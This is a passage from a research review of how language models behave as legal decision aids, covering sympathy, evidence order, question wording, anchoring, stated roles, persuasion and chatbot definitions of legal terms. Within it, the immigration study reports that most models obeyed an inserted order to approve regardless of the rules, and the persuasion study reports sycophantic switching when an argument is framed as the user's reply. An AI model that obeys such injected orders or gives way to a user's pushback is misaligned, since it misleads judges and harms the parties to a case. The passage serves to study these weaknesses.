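The models' effect size, measured by Cohen's h, was 0.003. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The judges' affirmance rates of 93% and 56% in the war-crimes appeal give an h of about 0.92. Chun and Elkins cite a range of 0.3 to 0.8 for people, but it comes from studies of other tasks, including ones where jurors had to disregard inadmissible evidence. Nobody gave these nine decisions to human participants.

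The prompts told the models to ignore personal stories, so the experiment may have tested only whether they follow instructions. To check this, Chun and Elkins removed that instruction, and the shift was still only +1.0 points. When they also deleted the rules that made such stories inadmissible and mixed the story in with the facts, the shift was +2.4 points. The confidence interval for this hardest version runs from −1.1 to +5.8, so it doesn't rule out an effect larger than the 3 points they treat as negligible.

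Chun and Elkins's closest test to legal work used five immigration decisions. Emotional stories raised approvals by 0.8 points, a small but statistically detectable effect. In an asylum case about a filing deadline, accounts of torture made no difference. The largest shift for any one model was 6.1 points, in Llama-3-8B, a small model. But when the researchers inserted a direct order to approve regardless of the rules, seven of the eight models complied.

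### Emotion in moral judgments

Models respond more to emotion when they have no rule to apply. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) added an emotion to each of 4,678 contested situations from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. For example, "completely cutting my teenage daughter from the internet" became "Feeling relief, I completely cut my teenage daughter from the internet", or the same sentence with sadness instead of relief. Seven models rated how acceptable the behaviour was, from 1 to 7.

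Positive emotions mostly raised the ratings and negative ones mostly lowered them. The small model Qwen-3-8B's ratings changed the most, by +1.21 and −1.15 points, while GPT-5.1's changed by only +0.12 and −0.24. In a second test, the models rated reasonable and unreasonable claims about what someone deserves. For example, a speaker might expect a boyfriend to pay for dinner because it is an anniversary (reasonable) or because the speaker cheated on him (unreasonable). Adding an emotion made the unreasonable claims score higher than the reasonable ones in up to 20% of groups for the worst model, but in only 3–4% for GPT-5.1.

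Unlike the other negative emotions, remorse made behaviour more acceptable to the models. The judges leaned the same way with the remorseful Horvat. Such shifts are not simply errors, because how people feel about what they did can be part of what makes it better or worse, whereas an applicant's distress cannot change a credit score.

Saim and Jiang conclude that people do not show the same systematic shifts, but they had only four people rate 100 of the situations. These people's ratings shifted by an average of +0.20 for positive emotions and +0.25 for negative ones, and the raters disagreed a good deal. GPT-5.1's shifts are about as large as theirs.

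Liu found that models reacted more strongly to victims than people did, at least in one story. The "virtuous victim" effect is the tendency to see people as more moral because someone has wronged them. In an earlier experiment with people, being a victim raised ratings of moral character by 0.5 points on a 9-point scale. In Liu's story of the student with the broken iPad, the increase was 0.5 for DeepSeek V3.1, 0.7 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.9 for ChatGPT 5 Instant, 1.4 for ChatGPT 5 Thinking and 1.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

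A more serious story, about a sexual assault, was less informative. ChatGPT 5 Instant gave the woman the top score of 9 even when nothing had happened to her, which left no room for an increase, and three of the five models gave no usable answers for one version of the assault. Other biases were weaker in the models than in people. Replacing an expert witness from Yale with one from Ohio State raised the rated likelihood of a death sentence by 0.1 to 0.6 points out of 10, compared with 1.5 points in the human study that Liu used as a benchmark.

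### Why the results differ

The type of task probably explains much of the disagreement, since results differed even for the same model. Llama-3.3-70B was tested in both the threshold experiment and the Reddit experiment. Hardship stories had no detectable effect on its approvals (+0.8 points), but a single emotional word moved its moral ratings by almost half a point in either direction.

One difference between the loan decision and the moral rating is that a rule settles the loan decision. If the score is below 680, the story is irrelevant, and the model can identify it as such. A moral rating has no such rule, so any detail may count. The accident case fits this pattern only in part. Like the judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick followed the law less often under South Dakota's loose standard than under Wyoming's rule, but the extra freedom did not make them favour the sympathetic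 party.

The form of the answer also matters, because an influence too small to change a yes-or-no decision can still change an amount. Suppose a model rates the strength of the case against a defendant at 90 out of 100, and a sympathetic portrait lowers that to 75. If the model convicts above 50, the portrait doesn't change the verdict, but it could take months off the sentence if the model also has to choose a prison term. This may partly explain why statistics about public anger raised all five models' average predictions in the Chinese labour cases, where the answer was a sum of money.

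Newer and larger models also tend to do better, but age and size don't fully explain the results. Hardship stories had no effect on Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, in the threshold experiment, while ChatGPT 5 Thinking, a much stronger model, showed a virtuous-victim effect nearly three times as large as the human one. A clear rule seems to protect even a weak model, and a strong model can still react to a victim when it has no rule to apply.

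Sympathy seems most likely to affect a model in sentencing, because judges usually have wide discretion over how much punishment to impose. The experiments in which models ignored sympathy did not test sentencing. A better test would give the same models one criminal case, with and without a sympathetic defendant, and ask for both a verdict under a clear rule and a sentence within a wide range.

### Consistent sentences from models

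*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) examines sentencing but addresses a different question. It compares sentences from GPT, Gemini and Claude with those of 123 retired judges in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges' and were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were, which the study takes as a sign that well-prompted models can sentence more accurately than people.

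Less variation is valuable in itself, since a defendant's sentence shouldn't depend on which judge is on duty. But when accuracy is measured by closeness to the average sentence, a consistent model can easily score well. Suppose five judges give 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 years. Their average is 6, and their sentences differ from it by an average of 2.4 years. A model that always gives 8 years differs by only 2, so it counts as more accurate than the judges, even though it is always two years harsher than their average.

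The average sentence may be biased. If the description of a crime angers all the judges and each adds a year, the average rises by a year, and a model that matches the average reproduces the effect of that anger. The study acknowledges that nobody knows the correct sentence and uses the average as a minimal standard. This standard is reasonable for measuring how much sentences vary, but it cannot reveal an error that all the judges share.

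A model can also be consistent and still discriminate. If it sentenced every defendant with a sympathetic life story to 40 months and every other defendant to 48 for the same crime, repeating either prompt would always produce the same sentence. The eight-month difference would appear only when the life story changed. In the JudiFair audit by Hu and colleagues, the more consistent models tended to show more detectable bias.

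Consistency can also make a bias more harmful. When judges decide without AI, one may be moved by a defendant's remorse and another irritated by it, so their reactions partly cancel out across a court system. If they all relied on the same model, any bias it had would push their decisions in the same direction.

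## Order, wording, stated role and argument in the request

A request can favour one answer even without emotional language. The order of the evidence, the phrasing of the question, a score from an earlier review, the user's stated role and the quality of each side's argument can all change a model's answer even when the facts stay the same. The experiments on order, role and argument used legal material. Those on phrasing and earlier scores tested models as graders of text, a use called "LLM-as-a-judge" that is unrelated to courts.

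### One burglary, two requests

The two requests below, invented for illustration, describe the same burglary.

> Request A: You are assisting a judge. Marek is accused of burgling a shop at 11 p.m. Police found his fingerprint on the counter, and a neighbour saw a man of his build running away. Marek had bought cigarettes in the shop that afternoon, and a friend says he was at her flat until midnight. The prosecution argues that he is guilty. The defence argues that a customer's fingerprint on a shop counter proves only that he was a customer. Is the evidence sufficient to convict him?

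> Request B: You are assisting a prosecutor. Marek is accused of burgling a shop at 11 p.m. He had bought cigarettes in the shop that afternoon, and a friend says he was at her flat until midnight. Police found his fingerprint on the counter, and a neighbour saw a man of his build running away. The prosecution argues that the sighting confirms the fingerprint and that a friend has a motive to lie. The defence argues that he is innocent. An earlier review rated the evidence 3 out of 10. Is the evidence insufficient to convict him?

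| Feature | Request A | Request B | Effect it could trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of evidence | Defence evidence last | Prosecution evidence last | Order effect: Marek seems more likely to be guilty in B |
| Question | "Sufficient" | "Insufficient" | Question polarity: a model that tends to say yes favours conviction in A and acquittal in B |
| Earlier score | None | 3 out of 10 | Anchoring: the evidence seems weaker in B |
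| User's role | Judge | Prosecutor | Role-conditioned selection: the answer to B stresses what helps the prosecution |
| Better argument | Defence | Prosecution | Persuasion: the model leans towards conviction in B |

Some of these effects push the verdict in opposite directions, so a model might give the same verdict both times even though several of the changes had affected it. If the verdicts differed, nobody could tell which change was responsible. Some of the experiments below have the same problem.

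### The order of the evidence

Evidence should count the same wherever it appears in the file. Suppose the odds that Marek is guilty start at 1 to 1, the neighbour's sighting multiplies them by 6, and the friend's alibi divides them by 3. The odds end at 2 to 1 whichever piece of evidence comes first.

In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 meet this standard. They used simplified versions of six real Polish criminal cases, each with a passage suggesting guilt and a passage suggesting innocence. The models read the passages in one order or the other and rated the probability of guilt from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty). In half of the trials, they also gave a rating after the first passage. Each model completed 720 trials. The human ratings came from an earlier experiment with 120 people in Poland, including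 judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and laypeople.

| Who rated | Ratings given | Average when exonerating evidence came last | Average when incriminating evidence came last | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Final only | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 |
| People | Halfway and final | 4.00 | 5.77 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o | Final only | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 |
| GPT-4o | Halfway and final | 4.24 | 6.04 | 1.80 |
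| GPT-5.2 | Final only | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.2 | Halfway and final | 4.75 | 5.35 | 0.60 |

Both people and models rated guilt higher when the incriminating evidence came last. GPT-5.2 had by far the smallest gap. These are raw averages, and the mix of cases varied a little between groups, so the smallest gaps are only approximate.

The halfway rating widened the gap for people and for both models. In people, it strengthened the effect of whatever came last, in either direction, whereas GPT-4o's final ratings went up in both orders. Bessis and colleagues suggest that the model may have anchored on its own earlier answer, but simply answering twice could also be the cause. Asking an unrelated question halfway through would help to separate the two explanations.

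The order effect matters for judges who upload a file in instalments. If a judge uploads the prosecution's papers, asks for a first impression and then adds the defence's papers, the effect would tend to help the defendant. The reverse order would hurt the defendant, and asking for a first impression between the two uploads would increase the harm.

Bessis and colleagues also tried three changes to the standing instructions, telling the model to act as an impartial legal expert, to reason carefully, or to be prepared to justify its rating from the case description. None removed the order effect. The instruction to reason carefully reduced GPT-4o's gap by 0.32 points, from an average of about 1.5, but made no reliable difference to GPT-5.2's. The instruction to be prepared to justify the rating widened GPT-5.2's gap by 0.39 points, from about 0.4.

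That result is discouraging, since a careful judge would ask for justification. However, the models never wrote a justification, because they were asked for only a number. A model that has to set out the evidence on both sides before rating it might do better, but this experiment didn't test that. A judge can also check for the problem by submitting the file in both orders and comparing the answers.

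The models rated probabilities in legal cases but did not give verdicts. A shift from 4.8 to 5.0 would not be enough to convict anyone when guilt must be proved beyond reasonable doubt. It could matter more in civil cases, where the claimant often only has to show that a claim is more likely true than not.

### "Is it so?" and "Is it not so?"

A consistent grader that answers yes to "Is this text toxic?" must answer no to "Is this text non-toxic?" Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, asked 14 models both kinds of question about the same material. The models judged whether answers were true, whether texts were toxic, whether sentences were grammatical and whether a chatbot's reply gave usable help with a forbidden goal. Each task had 1,000 items except the last, which had 300.

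Every model gave contradictory answers, from 5.7% of pairs for GPT-5-mini to 66.3% for Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. The rate was 5.8% for GPT-5 and 7.6% for GPT-4o. Two small models had rates above 50%, which is worse than answering at random.

In one example, the forbidden goal was to write a phishing email, and the chatbot had written a message urging an IT department to change its passwords. Asked whether the reply gave usable guidance, a grader said yes, because the message could trick people into changing their credentials. Asked whether the reply avoided giving such guidance, the grader also said yes, because suggesting a password change is not a way of capturing credentials. Each explanation sounds plausible on its own, so a judge who asked only one version of the question would see a confident explanation and have no reason to suspect that the other version would produce the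 opposite one.

The Llama models tended to lean towards yes and OpenAI's models towards no, while the Qwen models varied. The leanings were below 4 percentage points except in one Qwen model, which leaned towards no by 18 points. A judge therefore can't correct for the effect by assuming that every model leans towards yes.

Some of the inconsistency may have causes other than polarity, such as small models misreading negations. Hwang and colleagues reduced random variation where the models allowed it, but some of the 5.8% for GPT-5 could still be variation that would appear if one asked the same question twice.

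None of this material concerned law, so the findings may not carry over to legal questions. The mechanism should apply to any yes-or-no question, including whether a word in a statute covers the facts, but legal questions are harder to reverse. A model that answers no to both "Has the prosecution proved that Marek did it?" and "Has Marek proved that he didn't?" may be applying the law correctly, because the prosecution bears the burden of proof. A legal version of the experiment would need true opposites, such as "sufficient" and "insufficient", and a clear statement of who has to prove what.

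### A number already in view

The dice experiments showed that an irrelevant number can change the sentence a lawyer gives. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar effect in models that grade text. They had eight models grade 20 fixed texts, including summaries, code reviews, stories and factual answers, on a scale from 0 to 5. A grade of 4 or more counted as acceptance.

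In one condition, the model saw only the task, the text and the grading criteria. In another, it also saw a statement that the text was a revision. In the third, it saw the attempt number and a "prior score" as well. This score was a random number below 4, but the researchers did not tell the model this. About 185,000 of the 192,000 attempted gradings produced a usable score.

Adding the full set of information, rather than none, lowered the average grade for seven of the eight models. The average fell by 0.71 points with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.41 with GPT-4.1, 0.27 with DeepSeek-R1 and only 0.03 with Llama 3.3 70B. Llama 3.1 8B showed no detectable effect. The share of texts that passed fell by 22 percentage points with Claude and 14 with GPT-4.1.

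It is less clear that this is anchoring in the usual sense, where a higher number produces a higher answer. On one story, GPT-4.1's average grade fell from 5.00 to 4.36 when the prompt included a prior score, but it hardly mattered whether that score was 1.0 or 3.9. The model may have reacted to being told that someone had rejected the text. On one summary, by contrast, each extra point in the prior score raised GPT-4.1's grade by about 0.27 points, which is close to the effect that a student's sentencing demands had on judges. But each result comes from a single text chosen for closer study, and Kapetanovic and colleagues never tested a high prior score. They also point out that the attempt number changed along with the score, so they can't attribute the whole effect to the score.

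A grader that believes a prior score is real might also be right to give it some weight, as people do with advice. The next test is more informative because it had correct answers. It used 441 commercial messages that humans had sorted into three categories by whether they complied with a campaign's rules. An older model had already classified the messages, and about half of its labels were wrong.

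Kapetanovic and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to classify the messages again. Where the older model had been wrong, GPT-4.1 gave the right label 21.6% of the time on its own but only 11.3% when it saw the older model's wrong label. Where the older model had been right, the researchers showed GPT-4.1 a wrong label, and its accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. Of the 167 messages it had classified correctly on its own, it switched to the suggested wrong label for 17, or about 10%. This measure resembles the usual test for automation bias in people.

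Telling the model to ignore the earlier result helped in one test and failed in another. In the test with messages, the warning brought the average loss of accuracy to zero, although GPT-4.1 still switched to the wrong label in 7 of 163 cases. In the test with the summary, the grade dropped by 0.46 points with the warning and 0.43 without it. Asking the model to analyse the text step by step increased the drop to 0.63, so leaving the number out is safer.

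In court, the closest parallel is a model that reviews a decision with the original outcome in its prompt. The study gives some reason to expect the model to miss errors it would otherwise have caught. But appeal courts must often by law defer to the trial court on certain points, so favouring the earlier decision is not always a bias. The study's finding applies better to a fresh assessment, such as a second opinion on damages, where the first figure should have no authority.

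*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) adds a small piece of legal evidence. It gave a decision model called Jev a sentencing task based on the dice experiments, with possible sentences of 3 to 9 months. Jev's average implied sentence generally rose as the dice total increased from 5, though it fell as the total went from 2 to 4. Jev also answered nine trick questions correctly in all 500 attempts at each, so doing well on puzzles that catch out hasty thinkers evidently doesn't protect a model from the influence of an irrelevant number.

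### The role the user states

In *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025) tested whether models summarise a judgment differently depending on the role the prompt assigns them, as a prosecutor and a defence lawyer would. They had o1 and Llama 3.3 70B summarise 200 decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, half criminal and half private law. For criminal cases, the prompt assigned the role of judge, prosecutor or defence lawyer, or no role. For private law cases, lawyers for the plaintiff and the respondent replaced the prosecutor and defence lawyer.

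Other models then listed the facts in each decision, labelled them as favourable or unfavourable to one side, and checked which of them each summary included. The main measure for criminal cases is:

favourability = share of pro-defence facts included − share of anti-defence facts included

If a summary includes 60% of the facts that help the defence and 55% of those that hurt it, its favourability is 5 percentage points.

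The differences between roles were small. With GPT-4o as the evaluator, summaries for defence lawyers scored 1.2 points and those for prosecutors 0.1. With a DeepSeek model as the evaluator, the scores were 4.1 and 1.9. Summaries with no assigned role scored almost 5 points with both evaluators, so they favoured the defence more than those written for defence lawyers. These results fit poorly with Cho and colleagues' claim that the criminal cases show strong and consistent patterns.

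The results on the court's legal reasoning give better support for a role effect. All summaries included more of the reasoning that hurt the defence than of the reasoning that helped it, by about 3 points in summaries for defence lawyers and 10 in summaries for prosecutors. Cho and colleagues consider these results less stable than those on facts, but the gap of about 7 points between the two roles appeared with both evaluators.

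Human readers noticed a far greater difference. Three annotators with Swiss legal training read summaries of ten cases, five of them criminal. In the criminal cases, they judged all the summaries o1 wrote for defence lawyers favourable to the defence, but less than 20% of those it wrote for prosecutors. Five cases is a small sample and the annotators agreed with each other only moderately, but the contrast suggests that much of the slant lies in emphasis and argument, which a count of included facts would not measure.

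Any effect is hard to attribute to the stated role alone, because the prompts also gave different instructions. The model playing a defence lawyer had instructions to summarise arguments supporting the client and to rebut the likely counterarguments. The model playing a prosecutor had instructions to consider both incriminating and exculpatory facts, as Swiss law requires of prosecutors. The models largely followed these instructions. It remains unclear whether simply writing "I am a prosecutor" would change a summary, or whether, as Cho and colleagues worry, a model might infer the user's role from earlier conversations and adapt without being told.

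Judges face a more immediate risk from summaries that someone else requested. If a lawyer pastes a summary into a brief without the prompt that produced it, the judge may take it for a neutral account. Cho and colleagues used finished judgments, so their results apply most directly to research on precedents. They apply less to summaries of evidence, because no court has yet decided which facts are true.

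### The quality of each side's argument

Judges should respond to good arguments, but the outcome shouldn't depend mainly on who has the better lawyer. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Oisin Suttle of Maynooth University and David Lillis of University College Dublin tested how models handle this tension. They chose 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the real judges had disagreed, so that either result was legally defensible. The models received short summaries of the appeals, not the trial evidence.

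Four models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments for the two sides. Suttle and Lillis then ran 24,000 trials in which 20 model set-ups acted as the judge, each time reading one argument per side from different advocates. Since chance decided which advocate argued which side, each should win about half of the time if the quality of its arguments makes no difference. The measure of persuadability is how far the results depart from that:

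persuadability = |wins of one advocate − wins of the other| / (2 × number of trials)

If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials, persuadability is (75 − 25)/200, or 0.25. The minimum is 0 and the maximum is 0.5.

All 20 set-ups were persuadable to some extent. The stronger advocate typically won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on which model was the judge. The strongest advocate won between 63% and just over 90% of the time against the weakest.

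A model with a low persuadability score may have formed its own view, or it may be unable to tell a good argument from a bad one. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning had the lowest average persuadability, but when Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the parties and their arguments, its decision changed in 58% of trials. It also changed its decision in 82% of trials after reading a single argument against its initial answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its decision in only 11% of trials when the order was reversed and in 7% to 11% after a one-sided argument, which looks much more like independent judgment. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed their decisions in 14% to 18% of trials when the order was reversed, a high rate given that the order has no legal significance.

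The one-sided test also showed a form of sycophancy. Claude Sonnet 4.5, at its higher reasoning setting, switched sides in 11% of trials when the prompt contained only the facts and the opposing argument. It switched in 55% when the prompt also contained its own earlier decision and presented the argument as the user's reply. GPT-5.1 was slightly less likely to switch with the second prompt. So a judge who argues with a model until it agrees may learn very little from its agreement. Presenting both sides' arguments at once largely avoids the problem, because the model then has no single user's view to agree with.

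Whether it is a fault for a model to be persuaded depends partly on what persuades it, since a new legal point should count for more than fluent prose. To separate the two, Suttle and Lillis had the same model argue both sides and gave only one side a summary of the lawyers' arguments from the real case. The side with the summary won more often in all eight pairings, with success rates from 51% to 68%. Legal content therefore has some effect, but most of these advantages were small, so it probably doesn't explain all of the difference between strong and weak advocates.

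Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on which was more persuasive in only 100, barely more than chance would produce, so their opinions do little to settle the matter. Both graduates rated GPT-5.1's arguments highest, as the models did. The models also consistently rated GPT-4o's arguments least persuasive, but neither graduate did.

Suttle (2026), in *Judge Dread?*, warns that easily persuaded models would favour parties who can afford the best advocates, human or AI. He adds that nobody knows whether the models are more persuadable than human judges, because the experiment tested only models. The choice of cases raises the figures, because a better argument should rarely change the result on an easy legal question.

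### From the summary to the reader

All of these experiments measure only the model's answer. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, published by Harvard Law School, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) studied how AI summaries affect their readers, with 206 students from nine American law schools. They collected the data between January and April 2022, before ChatGPT existed. The summaries came from a commercial tool that summarised legal complaints, the documents that begin a lawsuit.

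Each student read the same three complaints, about racial discrimination at work, a company's operating agreement and debt collection. Some had a one-sentence AI summary beside the text, some had AI highlighting of important words, some had both and some had neither. They answered factual questions, rated how strongly they agreed that the plaintiff should win, and explained why.

Highlighting alone cut the average time by 30%, from about 22 minutes to 16. Summaries alone saved no time, and students with both tended to be slower than those with highlighting alone. Accuracy on the factual questions was between 85% and 88% in all four groups.

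Neither kind of help detectably changed the students' views on whether the plaintiff should win. The length and complexity of their explanations did not change either, nor did the proportion who scrolled to the end of the complaint. For accuracy, Nielsen and colleagues could rule out a medium-sized difference between the highest and lowest groups, but not a small one. The result on the students' views is weaker, because failing to detect a shift among 206 people doesn't show that there was none.

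The summaries were not entirely neutral. One read, "Defendant discriminated against Plaintiff on the basis of his race", which states an allegation as fact. Such sentences had no visible effect, which is mildly reassuring. But a complaint contains the same accusations at greater length, so the summary added little slant beyond what the students would have met anyway. Nielsen and colleagues had also picked only summaries that two lawyers considered good enough to publish, so the experiment can't show what happens when a summary leaves out the alibi or puts the prosecution's evidence last.

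The students also had the full complaint, no time limit and questions that made them go back to the text. A judge with many cases may read the summary instead of the file, and the summary's omissions would then have much more influence. Law students are also an imperfect stand-in for judges, who seemed more influenced by sympathy than students in the war-crimes appeal used in *Judge AI*.

A more direct test would be to give judges the same file with either a balanced summary or one written for the prosecution, and compare their decisions. Half the judges could have a strict time limit, to see whether the slant matters more when there is no time to check the summary against the evidence.

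## Judge Newsom's questions to chatbots about ordinary meaning

In 2024, Judge Kevin Newsom of the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit asked chatbots what two disputed legal terms mean, and published his questions and their answers. His opinions show the prompt, the output and the judge's reaction in real cases, which none of the experiments above could do. They don't show that the answers affected either judgment, because the court decided both cases on other grounds.

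Both disputes were about ordinary meaning, the sense that ordinary speakers would give a word. Many American judges start with that meaning when they interpret a contract or statute, usually with the help of dictionaries.

### A trampoline and a robbery

In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.*, the Eleventh Circuit (2024) considered whether an insurer had to cover a claim against James Snell, who had installed an in-ground trampoline with a retaining wall and a decorative wooden cap. His policy covered "landscaping" but did not define the term. Snell lost because he had said in his insurance application that he did no work on recreational or playground equipment, and Alabama law treats the application as part of the policy.

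Before the court settled on that ground, Newsom had spent hours on the meaning of "landscaping". Dictionary definitions differed. The work shown in photographs didn't look like landscaping to him, but he couldn't say why. One of his clerks then asked ChatGPT, "What is the ordinary meaning of 'landscaping'?" It described landscaping as changing the visible features of land for aesthetic or practical purposes, for example by planting trees or installing paths and fences. This matched Newsom's sense that landscaping can be functional and need not involve plants.

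Newsom was wary of accepting a definition just because he agreed with it, so he also asked, "Is installing an in-ground trampoline 'landscaping'?" ChatGPT answered that it "can be considered a part of landscaping". Google's Bard answered that it was landscaping under a broad definition but not under a narrow one centred on vegetation, and that it was a matter of opinion. Newsom concluded only that Snell's work might be landscaping. The photographs and his experience of the language had inclined him towards opposite answers, so the episode can't show whether he favoured advice he already agreed with.

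In the second case, Joseph Deleon robbed a convenience store in about a minute, pointing a gun at the cashier but, as far as the record shows, never touching him. Federal sentencing guidelines raise the offence level for a robbery if the robber "physically restrained" someone. Rosenbaum (2024), writing for the court in *United States v. Deleon*, held that earlier decisions required the increase because the gun had left the cashier no choice but to comply. In separate opinions, she and Newsom both argued that those decisions had misread the phrase. Rosenbaum relied on dictionary definitions of the two words. Newsom agreed with her and also asked ChatGPT, "What is the ordinary meaning of 'physically restrained'?" ChatGPT described it as limiting someone's movement by physical force or a device such as handcuffs.

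Claude gave a similar definition, but its wording changed when Newsom repeated the question, which unsettled him. So he asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the same question ten times each, in a new chat every time. The 30 answers varied in length and examples but shared what he called a common core, the use of tangible force through touch or an object. He explained the variation by saying that chatbots' default settings add some randomness and that people in the street would also define the phrase in slightly different words.

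The comparison with people in the street is loose, since ten answers from Claude are not the views of ten speakers. Newsom also never changed the question, so he measured random variation but not the effect of wording. Several of the definitions included confining someone to a space, and the trial judge had found that the gun kept the cashier where he was standing, so a prosecutor could have quoted the same answers to argue for the opposite result.

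### Newsom's case for asking

Newsom's main argument is that models learn from ordinary language. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, was trained on 400 to 500 billion words, and he understands the training data of such models to range from novels to comment threads. He expects a model trained on such data to predict how people generally use a word. Models can also handle phrases that dictionaries don't define, such as "physically restrained".

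Newsom's queries were also free, whereas a court can't afford to survey thousands of people about every disputed word. Another alternative, corpus linguistics, involves counting a word's uses in large collections of text, but critics object that the people who compile the collections have too much discretion. Finally, a judge can publish every query and answer, which Newsom recommends as a best practice. He points out that judges rarely explain why they chose one dictionary definition over another.

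Newsom proposes models as one aid alongside dictionaries and does not want judges to apply a chatbot's answer mechanically. In hindsight, he prefers his general question about "landscaping" to the one about the trampoline, because he thinks judges should use a model to learn how people use a word and then apply the word themselves. He also warns that models can invent facts and may underrepresent the speech of people who write little online. When he asked ChatGPT about "toboggan", it mentioned only the sled, although in the American South the word can also mean a knitted cap. He advises users to try several prompts and models and to report the range of results.

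### How far the answers depend on the question

Brandon Waldon and colleagues had already reversed models' answers to Newsom's two questions by making small edits to the wording. Because they were looking for edits that would do this, they showed that manipulation is possible but not how often innocent changes alter the answer. In *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025), Jonathan Choi used a model to write 2,000 paraphrases of each of five contract disputes and found that answers were considerably sensitive to wording. Some of the paraphrases may also have changed the meaning.

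In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) ran a larger and more controlled test. They asked 15 models, most of them small or old, whether the policy covered the loss in each of 138 short insurance disputes. They asked each question in nine forms that differed only in format. The table, calculated from the published counts, gives the share of cases in which each form produced a different answer from the majority of the nine forms for the same model and dispute.

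| Form of the question | Answer differed from the majority |
|---|---|
| Is John covered, yes or no? | 9% |
| Is John covered, no or yes? | 13% |
| Is John not covered? | 24% |
| Choose A (not covered) or B (covered) | 24% |
| Do you agree that John is covered? | 24% |
| Choose A (covered) or B (not covered) | 39% |
| Do you disagree that John is not covered? | 44% |
| Do you agree that John is not covered? | 50% |
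| Do you disagree that John is covered? | 61% |

A model gave the same answer to all nine forms in only 9 of 2,070 combinations of model and dispute. That figure overstates how inconsistent the models would be in practice, because few judges would ask the most confusing questions, some of which are also hard for people. GPT-4, the strongest model tested, gave the same answer to at least seven of the nine forms in 125 of the 138 disputes. But it gave both answers at least once in 133 of the 138, so anyone who tried all nine forms could almost always have found support for either side.

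The scoring method may account for some of the instability. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) found that scoring models by word probabilities or rigid matching makes them seem more sensitive to prompts than they are. Purushothama and colleagues used probabilities, comparing how likely "yes" and "no" were as the first word of the answer. They also read some answers by hand, but considered the probability method more reliable.

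A stable answer can still be wrong about ordinary meaning. To check this, Purushothama and colleagues used an earlier survey of more than 1,300 native English speakers, with about 30 answers per dispute. They measured a model's leaning as:

leaning = probability of "covered" − probability of "not covered"

With the plain yes-or-no question, GPT-4's leaning explained 60% of the variation in how many people thought the policy covered the loss. It predicted the majority's view in 83% of disputes, compared with 61% for always guessing "covered". The 83% is a best case, because the researchers used the human answers to choose the cut-off between yes and no. In one dispute, a sculptor's bathtub full of paint had leaked, and the policy covered escaping water. GPT-4's answer leaned strongly towards coverage, but only 17% of people thought the policy covered the loss.

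Whether 83% is good enough depends on the alternative. In *Traditional and Computational Canons* (2025), Eric Martínez used questions from decided American cases and found that GPT-4 agreed with most laypeople on 78% of them. He concluded that models can track popular understanding at least as well as courts do. Purushothama and colleagues reply that judges should hesitate to trust a system that is wrong a fifth of the time and gives no reliable sign of when it is wrong. Both points can be true, because a model might match the public as often as a judge does and still mislead a judge who treats its answer as a measurement of popular understanding.

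Newer models seem to have improved more in consistency than in accuracy. In *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider found that rewording questions changed GPT-5's answers relatively little when it reasoned before answering, but the answers still matched human judgments poorly. *Speaking of Language* (2026) reports that framing affects leading models less than small ones, but that leading models can still give implausible answers to yes-or-no questions. In *Deleon*, Newsom repeated a question and looked for a common core in the answers. This check would not catch an error that a model makes every time.

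Most of these tests asked a model to apply a word to the facts, the kind of question Newsom came to regret. A general definition may be more stable, but the judge still has to decide whether a trampoline alters "the visible features" of a garden in the relevant sense.

### Developers' influence

*Judges Shouldn't Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text* (Curl, Henderson and colleagues, 2025) challenges Newsom's claim about training data. A model that has only learned to predict text might respond to "What is landscaping?" with more questions, because lists of questions are common online. Developers therefore train it further, on much smaller sets of examples, to give helpful answers. These examples often come from researchers, hired workers abroad or other models rather than a cross-section of Americans. The paper attributes ChatGPT's frequent use of "delve" to workers in Nigeria and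 Kenya, where the word is more common in business English.

The insurance experiment confirms that later training can change interpretations. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model found coverage in 80 of the 138 disputes before it was trained to follow instructions, and in none afterwards. A Gemma model went from 39 to 131. But the best match with human answers improved in four of the six models tested before and after this training. In the largest Llama model, the share of variation explained rose from 25% to 52%. Later training therefore takes a model further from raw usage but can make it a better guide to what people think a word means.

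Curl and colleagues worry even more about deliberate influence. Someone at xAI, Elon Musk's company, had instructed its Grok 3 model to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. A similar hidden instruction could favour a developer in a contract dispute. This risk is hypothetical, since Curl and colleagues give no example of a company distorting the meaning of a legal term. Newsom had also considered the risk and suggested asking several companies' models. That would help against one company's self-interest but not against a bias the models share.

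Dictionaries also come from private publishers. Curl and colleagues answer that a chatbot, unlike a dictionary, can take a position on the case at hand, which invites more deference. This is a good reason not to ask a chatbot the trampoline question, but a weaker reason not to ask it for a definition.

### What publishing the prompt achieves

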